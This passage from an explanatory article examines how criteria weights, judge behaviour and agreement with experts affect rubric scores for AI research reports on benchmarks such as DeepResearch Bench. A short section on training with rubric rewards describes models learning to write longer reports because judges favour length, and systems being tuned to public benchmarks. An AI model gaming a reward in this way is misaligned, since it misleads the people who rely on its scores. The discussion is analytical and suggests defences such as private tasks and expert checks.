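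Oddly, removing both sets of weights did less harm than removing either one, but with only 300 pairs of reports, chance could easily produce this pattern. The weights may also have changed many more than two verdicts. If they corrected 12 wrong verdicts and made 10 correct ones wrong, the net gain would still be two.

Ranking the 16 systems with published scores on the benchmark by a plain average of their four dimension scores, instead of by their official scores, changes the order of only 3 of the 120 pairs. The official scores differ by 0.02 points in two of those pairs and by 0.45 in the third. In 96 of the 120 pairs, one system scores at least as high as the other on every dimension, so no fixed set of dimension weights could reverse their order. OpenAI's research agent could overtake Google's only if instruction following had about 95% of the weight. However, these scores are averages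 over many tasks, and individual reports are probably less consistent across dimensions.

Rankings on other benchmarks are also fairly stable when the weights change, except among close competitors. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests research agents on tasks that combine text and images, compared its official ranking with one based on equal weights. The rank correlation was 0.967, but the top two systems, 1.18 points apart in the official results, swapped places.

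*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) tested a Korean writing rubric that gives 40 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. Essays by all four language models still scored higher on average than the students' essays when the three dimensions, or the 16 criteria, had equal weights, but the order of the models varied.

Qian and colleagues tested different ways of combining scores while keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same. They measured how often the better of two answers got the higher total.

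| How the scores combine | Accuracy with DeepSeek as judge | Accuracy with Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat list, correlation-based weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, correlation-based weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Combining scores through the tree lowered accuracy by 0.60 and 1.67 points. The correlation-based weights, which use the whitening method from RRD, lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with one judge and raised it by 0.27 points, or about three pairs in a thousand, with the other.

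Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined. Another of their experiments supports this. When they removed the validity check from their method of writing rubrics, accuracy on a set of chat responses fell from 64.34% to 50.39%, about the same as guessing.

### Experiments in which weights mattered more

Yang and colleagues found larger effects when they tested ICW, their method of deriving weights from pairwise comparisons of criteria. They used six benchmarks in which each request has two responses and a known preference. All the weighting methods used the same criteria and yes/no verdicts. The table shows how often the preferred response got the higher total score, with half credit for a tie.

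| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model asked once for weights | Averaged weights, as in RACE | A few importance levels | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
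| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.756 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

ICW beat equal weights on every benchmark. Its largest gain, 4.2 points, was on Precise-IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions. Weights may help there because a response that breaks one of those instructions can be a poor answer even if it meets many minor criteria.

Asking a model once for weights gave worse results than equal weights on two of the six benchmarks. Averaging the weights from several requests, as RACE does for its dimension weights, beat equal weights on all six. ICW also lost much of its advantage when the model compared all pairs of criteria in one response instead of separately. On JudgeBench, ICW's accuracy fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights.

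Yang and colleagues tried five judge models on the six benchmarks, and ICW beat equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was ResearchQA with GPT-4.1-mini, where accuracy fell from 0.583 to 0.580. But the choice of judge could matter much more than the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Shen and colleagues, who developed RRD, also compared several weightings of the same criteria. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights assigned by a model and 73.3% with correlation-based weights. On about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses, the figures were 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%. The three weightings ranked in the same order with a Llama judge.

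But the criteria mattered far more than the weights. On JudgeBench, the same judge was 55.6% accurate without a rubric and only 42.9% accurate with one that a model wrote from the request alone. Even with equal weights, RRD's criteria raised accuracy 27 percentage points above that rubric's, while the best weights added another 3.3.

Small differences between weightings may have larger effects in training, because a model repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with rubric scores as the reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers rose from 16.7% before training to 19.1% with equal weights and 23.5% with ICW. The stronger Qwen3-4B reached 43.7% with equal weights and 46.4% with ICW.

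### Why the experiments disagree

In Qian and colleagues' flat list, a model had already rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, so they tested whether other methods could improve on a weighted rubric. They did not test equal weights. In Yang and colleagues' results, weighting criteria by a few levels of importance gained an average of 1.5 points over equal weights, while ICW gained 2.6. A baseline with importance ratings may therefore already include more than half of the gain available from weighting.

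ICW also had an advantage because Yang and colleagues chose its ratio and consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they chose these settings based on accuracy on the same examples, the reported gains are somewhat too large. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because in a test on four benchmarks, ICW's average accuracy was higher than the best competing method's at every ratio they tried from 2 upward.

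When verdicts are yes/no, weights can also help by breaking ties. Two responses that each meet six of ten criteria tie under equal weights, but unequal weights usually put one ahead if the six criteria differ. If 10% of pairs tie and the weights then pick the better response in 70% of those, accuracy rises by two points even if no other pair changes order. RACE's 0-to-10 scale produces far fewer ties, so its weights have less chance to help this way.

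The tasks differ too. In tests by Yang and colleagues, weights averaged as in RACE gained 1.5 points on average, but RACE's own weights gained only 0.22 points on research reports. Research reports may depend less on a few decisive requirements than short answers do. But 300 pairs are too few to rule out a real gain of about a point, so the RACE ablation is only weak evidence that weights never help.

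### Why different weights often give the same order

Reports that do well on one criterion often do well on others. Moving weight from one criterion to another then makes little difference, because the same reports benefit from both. The correlation between the total scores under two sets of weights shows how strong this effect is:

$$r = \frac{w^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(w^\top \Sigma\, w)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

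Here $w$ and $v$ are the two sets of weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the scores. The formula becomes simpler if one set is equal, all the scores vary by the same amount, and every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$. For $n$ scores, it is then

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The charging-station example in RACE's prompt weights its four dimensions at 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The squares of these weights add up to 0.275. If the dimension scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the weighted totals have a correlation of √(0.85/0.855) ≈ 0.997 with equally weighted totals. If the dimension scores are independent, that correlation drops to √(0.25/0.275) ≈ 0.953.

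Even a small drop in correlation, to values as high as these two, can reverse the order of many pairs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs that change order is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. The table compares the RACE weights with a rubric of 20 criteria in which one criterion has half the weight and the other 19 share the rest.

| Correlation between the scores | RACE example: correlation with equal weights | RACE example: pairs reversed | One criterion with half the weight: correlation with equal weights | One criterion with half the weight: pairs reversed |
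|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 2.4% | 0.975 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.982 | 6.0% | 0.832 | 18.7% |
| 0 | 0.953 | 9.7% | 0.436 | 35.6% |

Apart from breaking ties, better weights can't raise agreement with experts by more than the share of pairs they reverse. With a correlation of 0.8, the RACE weights would reverse about 7 of 300 pairs. If the RACE weights agreed with experts on 60% of those pairs and equal weights agreed with them on the other 40%, overall agreement would rise by only about half a percentage point. The reversed pairs also tend to have close scores, and experts may disagree about those too. The tiny effect in the RACE ablation is therefore roughly what one would expect if RACE's dimensions overlap as much as they seem to.

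Statisticians and psychologists noticed that equal weights work well long before anyone scored AI reports. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) proved that equal weights can replace the fitted weights in many prediction formulas with almost no loss of accuracy on the original data. Wainer also showed that equal weights are more robust than weights from least squares, the standard fitting method. Equal weights avoid picking up accidents of the sample because they aren't estimated from it.

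*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) extended the argument to decisions. An "improper" model is a weighted sum whose weights come from a non-optimal method, such as intuition or setting them all equal. The paper presents evidence that even these models predict numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition, and that equal weights are quite robust.

A similar problem could explain why asking a model once for weights sometimes did worse than using equal weights. Suppose four independent dimensions should have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but the model gets their relative importance backwards and gives them 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Compared with the right weights, equal weights would reverse the order of 6.3% of pairs, while the model's weights would reverse 12.6%.

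Weights can still matter in a rubric. Wainer and Dawes studied how to predict an outcome, so they could use data to test whether one formula worked better than another. Rubric weights also reflect what a reader values. If a city can't exceed its budget, giving equal weight to staying within budget and to headings would misrepresent its needs, even if those weights ranked past reports well. Equal weights also work best when the scores are on comparable scales and a higher score on each criterion indicates a better report. A criterion that rewards a fault can make the scoring worse at any positive weight.

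### Written weight and effective weight

A criterion's *effective weight* is its influence on the differences between reports, as opposed to the weight in the rubric. One way to measure it is

$$e_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's global weight, $s_k$ is its score and $S$ is the total. The effective weights sum to 1. If every report gets the same score on a criterion, its covariance with the total is zero, so its effective weight is zero whatever the rubric's writer chose.

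Suppose a short rubric for the Japan request has three criteria, and the scores on them are independent.

| Criterion | Written weight | Standard deviation of scores | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of people over 65 in each decade | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains how changing habits would affect demand | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Uses clear headings | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

The variance from the explanation is 0.3² × 1² = 0.09, and the variance from the headings is 0.2² × 3² = 0.36. Headings therefore account for 80% of the variance in the total, although they have the smallest assigned weight of the three. Raising the weight of the population figures from 0.5 to 0.7, and reducing the others in proportion, wouldn't change the order of these reports.

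The population figures should still keep their weight because a later report might omit them. But the current ranking is not evidence for or against that weight.

### Unequal influence from the judge's scores

The judge can make the effective weights unequal even when the written weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If a judge gives an average of 9 to reports with population figures and 3 to reports without them, the gain is 6. If it gives good explanations an average of 7 and poor ones 5, the gain is 2. With equal written weights, including the population figures adds three times as much to the total as giving a good explanation.

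Such differences may be common because some criteria are easier to judge. Pan and colleagues point out that judges can be almost certain about a length limit but much less certain about tone. In their tests, Fan and colleagues based the judge's score on how much more likely the judge was to answer "yes" than "no". With the small model Mistral-7B, the average gain was 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3, so influence varied widely between criteria.

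The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which show whether each response met each criterion. They then ranked the responses in each group by total score and counted the groups in which this ranking exactly matched the ranking by number of criteria met.

| Judge | Dataset | Original scores | Equal gains |
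|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% |

Rescaling made all four results worse, although it used information that an evaluator wouldn't normally have. In the first row, the number of perfectly ranked groups fell from 314 to 293 out of 417.

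To explain this, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' totals into three parts. For responses $i$ and $j$, with $K$ equally weighted criteria,

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

Here $R$ is the total, $S$ is the number of criteria a response meets, $\Delta_k$ is the gain of criterion $k$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $Y$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the judge's random error. The first part is higher for the response that meets more criteria. The second part depends on which response meets the criteria with large gains, so it can make the ranking more or less accurate. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the total ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the second part was higher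 for the better response and 86.44% when it was higher for the worse one.

Equal gains make the second part zero, but they can also increase the error. Suppose the judge's scores are typically off by one point on both the population figures and the explanation. To give both criteria a gain of 1, the evaluator divides the population scores by 6 and the explanation scores by 2. The typical errors become 0.17 and 0.5, so errors in the explanation scores now count three times as much as errors in the population scores. The judge scored the explanation unreliably, and its small gain had limited how much those scores affected the result.

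Fan and colleagues instead propose limiting extreme scores so that one very confident verdict can't outweigh several ordinary ones. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, this raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22%. Switching to the larger Qwen judge without adjusting the scores raised the share to 84.89%.

They also compared equal weights with the dataset's official weights and with weights that a small network learned from labelled examples. The official weights count "hard" criteria three times as much as "soft" ones. Because the official weights also determined the correct order in this test, one would expect them to do well.

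| Judge and type of score | Equal weights | Official weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, continuous | 75.82% | 75.82% | 76.20% |
| Mistral-7B, yes/no | 30.71% | 32.05% | 32.82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, continuous | 81.57% | 80.81% | 81.38% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes/no | 56.81% | 58.54% | 62.00% |

The official weights didn't beat equal weights for either judge when scores were continuous. Even the right weights can fail to help if the scores they multiply have unequal gains and errors. Both kinds of weights helped when scores were yes/no, which fits the idea that ICW succeeds partly by breaking ties.

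These experiments compare the ranking with the number or weight of criteria met, not with readers' preferences, and they use a different scale from RACE's. But an evaluator using any numerical scale can check whether the judge uses a wider range of scores on one criterion than on another, for example 2 to 9 on one and only 6 to 8 on the other. If so, rewriting the level descriptions or improving the judge is safer than automatically stretching the narrow range.

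### When weights deserve the effort

Choosing weights carefully matters most when reports are close in overall quality but have different strengths. For example, a small change in weights decides whether the forecasting report or the consumer report on Japan wins. If one report is better on every criterion, no positive weights can reverse the order, so the evaluator's time is better spent elsewhere.

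The weights also matter more when the criteria have low correlations. An evaluator can estimate the correlations from reports on the same task by systems of similar strength, then use the formula above to see how many pairs a new set of weights might reverse. If it might reverse 2% of pairs, a long debate about whether insight should have a weight of 0.30 or 0.35 probably isn't worthwhile. Improving the criteria or the judge may help much more.

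Unequal weights also make sense when a few requirements are essential. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a report that exceeds the user's budget loses only 5% of the score. Even sorting the criteria into essential, important and minor would give the budget more influence, and nobody would have to justify choosing a weight of 0.17 over 0.15. If exceeding the budget makes the whole report useless, the rubric needs a gate instead.

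Before making the weights more precise, the evaluator can test how much the existing ones affect the ranking. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* changes each dimension weight at random by up to 30%, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and recalculates the ranking, repeating this 2,000 times. The evaluator can also recalculate the ranking with equal weights. Neither test requires new judge calls, because the criterion scores stay the same.

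In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues varied how much credit a fact gets for the related facts below it, which changed the depth scores of the 16 systems. They count two systems swapping order as a "practical" reversal only if the systems are more than half a point apart both before and after the change. Raising the setting from 0.25 to 0.40 caused one practical reversal among 120 pairs, and lowering it to 0.10 caused two.

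The test should also match the decision that depends on the ranking. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) distinguishes between keeping the same winner, the same set of top items and a similar overall order. A buyer choosing one system needs a stable winner, while a buyer making a shortlist of three may not care if the top two swap places. If small shifts in the weights change the choice, the evaluator should ask the buyer which strengths matter most and set those weights more carefully.

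## Checking the scores against experts and reporting them

A rubric with clear criteria and stable rankings can still rank reports in an order that experts would reject. Before relying on a finished rubric, its designer should compare its scores with independent judgements of real reports.

### Choosing the reports and the readers

The tasks should resemble those the rubric is for, and the systems should be chosen just as carefully. If one report comes from a small chatbot and the other from a leading research agent, almost any scoring method will rank them correctly. A rubric for a leaderboard needs to be tested on several systems that score close together.

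The experts should score the reports without seeing the rubric's scores, the systems' names or one another's marks. In the human study for *DeepResearch Bench*, each person read four reports on a task. This is efficient because four reports make six pairs to compare, but the pairs aren't independent. If an expert misjudges one report, the three pairs that include it may all be wrong.

### Measuring agreement between the experts

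If the experts don't agree with one another, a mismatch between their average and the rubric means little. Du and colleagues measured agreement on each task with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*:

$$ICC = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (k-1)\,MSW}$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts, $MSB$ is $k$ times the variance of the reports' average marks, and $MSW$ is the variance of the experts' marks for a single report, averaged over all reports. The value is 1 if the experts agree on the mark for each report and the marks differ between reports.

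Suppose three experts and RACE score four reports on the electric bus request. All the numbers are invented.

| Report | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Experts' average | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 52 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 47 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 41 |

$MSB$ is 8.75 and $MSW$ is 1, so the coefficient is 7.75/10.75, or 0.72. The coefficient is negative when the experts differ so much about each report that the differences between the reports' average scores could easily be noise. Du and colleagues found negative values on 13 of the 50 tasks and left those tasks out of two of their four measures.

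This version of the coefficient also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Suppose three experts mark the same four reports. The first gives 4, 5, 5, 6, the second 6, 7, 7, 8 and the third 8, 9, 9, 10. They rank the reports identically, but the coefficient is −0.2. Subtracting each expert's average from their marks first would avoid this.

Some of the 13 tasks may also have failed by chance. If the true coefficient were about 0.3 on every task and the marks were normally distributed, a task with three experts and four reports would still give a negative coefficient about a quarter of the time. It is therefore safer to publish results both with and without the tasks on which experts disagreed.

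### Comparing the rubric with the experts

In the example, RACE and the experts' average rank five of the six pairs the same way. The exception is B and C, so the pairwise agreement rate is 83%.

The *rank correlation* compares the two orders. For $n$ reports without ties, it is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a report's two ranks. Swapping B and C gives 0.8. With four reports, the value can change only in steps of 0.2, so it makes sense to average it over many tasks. RACE's published average of 0.59 is about what one would get if it swapped first with second and third with fourth on every task.

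The ordinary (Pearson) correlation also uses the size of the gaps between scores. It is 0.875 here, largely because RACE and the experts both scored D far below the others. One very poor report can therefore produce a high correlation even if a method can't rank the good ones correctly.

The fourth measure in *DeepResearch Bench* is the correlation of system averages. The table compares the original results with *DeepResearch Bench*'s May 2026 test of GPT-5.5 as the new judge. All figures are percentages.

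| Measure | Plain grading prompt | RACE with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | RACE with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement rate | 58.89 | 71.33 | 73.00 |
| Correlation within tasks (37 tasks in the original study) | 40.30 | 60.24 | 65.35 |
| Rank correlation within tasks (37 tasks in the original study) | 43.75 | 59.12 | 59.23 |
| Correlation of system averages | 98.89 | 99.54 | 89.70 |
| Average of the four measures | 60.46 | 72.56 | 71.82 |

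GPT-5.5 with the full RACE method looks much worse than a plain grading prompt on the correlation of system averages, but it is much better on the other three measures. The correlation of system averages is extremely uncertain because it covers only four agents. A correlation of 0.897 from four points has a 95% interval from about −0.46 to 0.998, using Fisher's z approximation.

The last row is also misleading, because GPT-5.5 has a lower average than the earlier judge despite equaling or beating it on the three within-task measures. Its average is lower only because the fourth measure, which is unreliable, fell by almost ten points. An evaluator should report the measures separately and give most weight to the pairwise rate, since readers usually want to know which of two reports is better.

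Even RACE's pairwise agreement rate of 71.33% is imprecise. If the 300 pairs were independent, its 95% interval would be about 66% to 76%, but the pairs overlap, so the true interval is probably wider.

Agreement figures in other studies are just as easy to misread. *DR-Arena* (Gao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between an automatic evaluation and a public leaderboard of human preferences. With only six systems compared, this means that the two rankings differ in the order of exactly one neighbouring pair. This is a good result, but one more swap could have lowered the correlation to 0.89.

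In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, automatic scores differed from expert scores by an average of 0.72 for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on scales from 0 to 4, and 0.29 for factuality, on a scale from 0 to 2. A small average gap doesn't guarantee that a method ranks reports well. If experts gave half the reports 3 and half 4, a method that gave every report 3.5 would have an average gap of only 0.5 without distinguishing any of them.

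Agreement rates from different studies aren't comparable either. Han and colleagues built *DEER* on different tasks from those in *DeepResearch Bench*, so a higher rate in one study could mean that its reports were easier to tell apart. It is fairer, though still rough, to compare how much each method gains over a plain grading prompt on the same reports. For RACE, that gain was 12 points.

### What experts may miss

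The annotators for *DeepResearch Bench* spent about 22 minutes on each report, although Du and colleagues write in the same paper that a thorough review typically takes even a PhD-level evaluator 30 to 60 minutes. The study therefore probably captured informed first impressions. These are useful evidence about clarity and the quality of an argument, but 22 minutes is too short to check dozens of sources.

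Expertise alone doesn't make people reliable fact-checkers. In a controlled study reported in *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims whose correct answers the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time.

An expert and a model judge can thus agree that a report is excellent while both overlook the same false claim. Such claims are common enough to matter. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across AI search and research systems, and that deep research systems made many unsupported statements. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues) adds that current evaluation methods largely overlook whether a report explicitly supports its claims and arguments.

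A designer can test for this blind spot by deliberately damaging good reports. For the bus request, they might delete the evidence that a bus can complete its route, or attribute one city's results to another, without making the prose less fluent. If the score hardly changes, the rubric needs a separate check of evidence and sources, even if its scores closely match the experts' scores.

*DeepFact* also suggests a way to correct the experts' mistakes. When an automatic checker disagrees with a label, it submits evidence and an auditor decides whether to revise the label. A rubric's designer could do the same for pairs on which the rubric and the experts disagree. The designer should also recheck some pairs on which the two agree, because otherwise every correction would raise the rubric's agreement rate.

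### What *DeepResearch RewardBench* can test

*DeepResearch RewardBench* is a much larger test of model judges, though it uses existing rubric scores as its answer key. Liu and colleagues had judges choose the better of two reports and rank groups of three or four. The table shows some of their results.

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Full order of three | Full order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
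| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 4.2% |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs but did much worse than the other three at finding the best of three reports. The last column covers only 33 sets of reports, so its differences are less certain. An evaluator should test a judge in the same arrangement as the final scoring, because good results on pairs don't show that a model can rank four long reports at once.

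Specialized reward models, trained to predict which response people will prefer, did worse on pairs. The best chose correctly 68.1% of the time. Their training on ordinary chat responses doesn't seem to transfer well to research reports.

These results can't validate RACE, because RACE supplied many of the correct answers. They are even weaker evidence about its weights, because Liu and colleagues kept only the sets from *DeepResearch Bench* in which at least three of the four dimension scores followed the same order as the overall score. This filter removes many of the cases where dimensions conflict, which are the cases where the weights decide the winner.

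### Changes of judge and the current standings

A score that agrees well with experts can still mislead readers who compare it with a score from another paper, because the two may come from different judges. The original RACE study used a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. The team moved to the full release in July 2025, and GPT-5.5 became the official judge on 11 May 2026.

According to *DeepResearch Bench*, the team planned to accept results from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 on separate leaderboards until the end of May, and then only from GPT-5.5. The team promised to rescore the systems in the original paper, while other developers had to resubmit theirs. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reproduces the GPT-5.5 leaderboard as of 14 September 2026, including the four original research agents.

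| Agent from 2025 | Original score | Score with GPT-5.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 48.88 | 49.98 | +1.10 |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 47.84 | +0.86 |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 43.05 | +0.80 |
| Grok | 40.24 | 41.22 | +0.98 |

The order is the same, but every score rose by about a point. The judge may not be the only cause, because the team also changed how it removes citations from long reports. OpenAI's agent lost its tiny lead over Google's on instruction following and now trails by 0.93 points.

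A one-point shift could reorder the top of the leaderboard. The first three systems in September were ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch with 55.99, cellcog-max with 55.78 and SPIA DeepResearch with 55.12. The LongCat team scored four newer systems itself, outside the official ranking. LongCat's own system got 55.25, ChatGPT's agent with GPT-5.6 Sol got 54.95, Claude's with Opus 5 got 53.43, and Google's with Gemini 3.7 Flash got 50.21.

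Papers sometimes mix scores from different judges in one table. *Dr.Credit* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score its own agent, which got 46.1. The same table gives OpenAI's agent 46.9, a figure taken from an earlier paper that matches the 2025 result from a different judge. The table marks the borrowed numbers, but a reader could still conclude that the two agents are almost equal, which only scoring both with the same judge could show.

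All these RACE scores depend on reference reports that Google's agent wrote in April 2025. The leading system's score of 55.99 means its total is about 27% higher than the reference's. If the judge gives the reference 7 out of 10, the leader gets about 8.9, and even a perfect report would score only 58.8. The old references therefore leave little room to distinguish the best systems. Replacing them would create more room, but the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

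### Dimension scores and other weights

The LongCat report's lead of 0.30 points over ChatGPT's agent shows why dimension scores belong beside the total.

| Dimension | LongCat | ChatGPT | LongCat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 56.21 | 55.41 | +0.80 |
| Insight | 56.48 | 55.82 | +0.66 |
| Instruction following | 55.18 | 54.99 | +0.19 |
| Readability | 49.96 | 51.51 | −1.55 |
| Overall | 55.25 | 54.95 | +0.30 |

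A reader who wants the most thorough report might choose LongCat, while someone who needs a document for busy colleagues might prefer ChatGPT.

With equal dimension weights, LongCat's lead over ChatGPT shrinks to about 0.03. If the other three dimensions keep the proportions from RACE's charging-station example, ChatGPT scores higher once readability's weight passes about 0.28. That would be a reasonable weight for a report aimed at the general public, so neither system clearly ranks first.

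The official leaderboard is less sensitive to the weights. Equal weights reverse the order of only one of its 91 pairs of systems, two in the middle that are 0.41 points apart. Cellcog-max would overtake the leader only if insight had more than about 62% of the weight. These calculations take a few minutes but are approximate because they use published averages. An evaluator who has the scores for each task can get more accurate results by applying each set of weights before calculating RACE's ratio.

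It also helps to avoid averaging scores from different benchmarks. The LongCat report gives a "descriptive average" of four benchmarks, in which its system leads ChatGPT's by 2.39 points. Although the benchmarks have equal weights, RACE contributes less than 0.1 points of that lead, because its scores are close together, while *ResearchRubrics* contributes 1.4 points.

### Uncertainty over tasks

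Every benchmark is a sample of the requests people might make, and a different sample could change the ranking. To estimate this uncertainty, the evaluator first subtracts one system's score from the other's on each task. The standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of tasks. Suppose the differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 4 points over 100 tasks. The standard error is 0.4, and the 95% interval is about 0.8 points either side of the average. A lead of 0.30 would then be well within the noise, and the benchmark would need about 700 tasks for its interval to exclude zero.

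Using the score differences matters because some tasks are harder for every system. Subtracting removes much of that shared variation, which would remain in separate intervals for the two systems.

A *bootstrap* gives a similar interval without assuming a normal distribution. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead. After doing this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the range covered by the middle 95% of the leads as the interval. The same method works for agreement with experts, as long as the evaluator draws all six pairs from a task together.

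Resampling tasks can't show how much scores would change if a system generated its reports again or the judge scored them again. The LongCat team notes this limitation of its own intervals and adds that the same text can receive different judgements. Scoring about 20 reports three times would be a cheap way to estimate the judge's variation. Generating some of the reports again costs more, but it helps show whether a system performs well consistently, which buyers need to know.

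Both systems should also be scored on the same tasks. In the LongCat comparison, the number of scored reports varied between systems. A system that skipped a few difficult tasks could score more than 0.30 points higher for that reason alone.

### Training models to raise the score

Developers now use rubric scores as rewards in training, which makes any gap between the rubric and what readers want more serious. For example, if a judge gives slightly higher scores to long reports, the error might hardly affect a one-time comparison, but a model in training can learn to write longer and longer reports because they score higher. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which states that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

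*Dr.Credit* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,149 requests, with rubric satisfaction making up 70% of the reward for the final report. One version learned only from this reward, while another was also rewarded for finding useful evidence during the research.

| Stage | RACE score | Share of the reference's total |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3 | 68% |
| Reward for the final report | 43.2 | 76% |
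| Reward for the report and the research steps | 46.1 | 86% |

Training used different rubrics and a different judge from the RACE test, so the model can't have gained merely by learning one judge's quirks. Scores rose on all four dimensions, most on insight, which gained 10.1 points.

However, different judges can share biases. The reports grew longer during training, to between about 4,600 and 4,900 tokens on average, and 5% of the reward depended directly on length, up to a limit. Longer reports also tended to score slightly higher in Sharma and colleagues' study. Model judges produced all the scores in the table, so part of the gain could come from length. Having experts compare reports of similar length from before and after training would help separate the effect of length from any improvement in quality.

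The LongCat system shows what may happen when developers design a whole process around rubric scores. Its final editing stage removes repetition and coordinates the sections. In a test on part of *DeepResearch Bench II*, a later benchmark with thousands of yes/no criteria, leaving this stage out lowered the score by only 0.08 points. A team that cared only about this score could reasonably drop the stage to save money. The LongCat team kept it, but acknowledges that the reports can still be "lengthy, dense, or repetitive".

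Readability is also the lowest-scoring of the four dimensions for most of the leading systems on the RACE leaderboard. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because the maximum score on each dimension depends on how well the reference report did. If the reference report gets 8.5 out of 10 for readability, no report can score above 54.1 out of 100 on that dimension. The maximum is higher on dimensions where the reference report scores lower.

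An intermediate measure can also improve while the final one gets worse. The LongCat team scored its research plans on how well they covered a task's requirements. One round of criticism and revision raised plan coverage from 60.47% to 63.14%, but the score of the finished reports fell from 85.13 to 84.34. The drop is small and comes from a subset of tasks, so it may be due to chance. Still, a developer who checked only the plan scores would have considered the change a success.

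Developers can also tune a system to a public benchmark without training on it directly. *DeepResearch Bench*, for example, publishes its 100 requests and scoring criteria. The evaluator can guard against such tuning by keeping some tasks private, changing them regularly and adding a second judge from another company.

The expert study also needs updating. When *DeepResearch Bench* tested GPT-5.5 as a judge, it reused the 200 reports from four agents that its annotators had scored in 2025. The current leaders score about six points higher than the best of those four, and nobody has shown that the judge still agrees with experts on 73% of pairs at that level. A new study could focus on systems within two or three points of one another, where a wrong preference is most likely to change the ranking.

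### What a published score should state

A reader should be able to find the following next to any rubric score, or one link away:

- **System:** its exact version and settings, the date it wrote the reports, and how many attempts it had.
- **Tasks:** how many the evaluator scored, which reports were missing, and whether those counted as zero.
- **Rubric:** its version, who wrote the criteria and weights, and where to read them.
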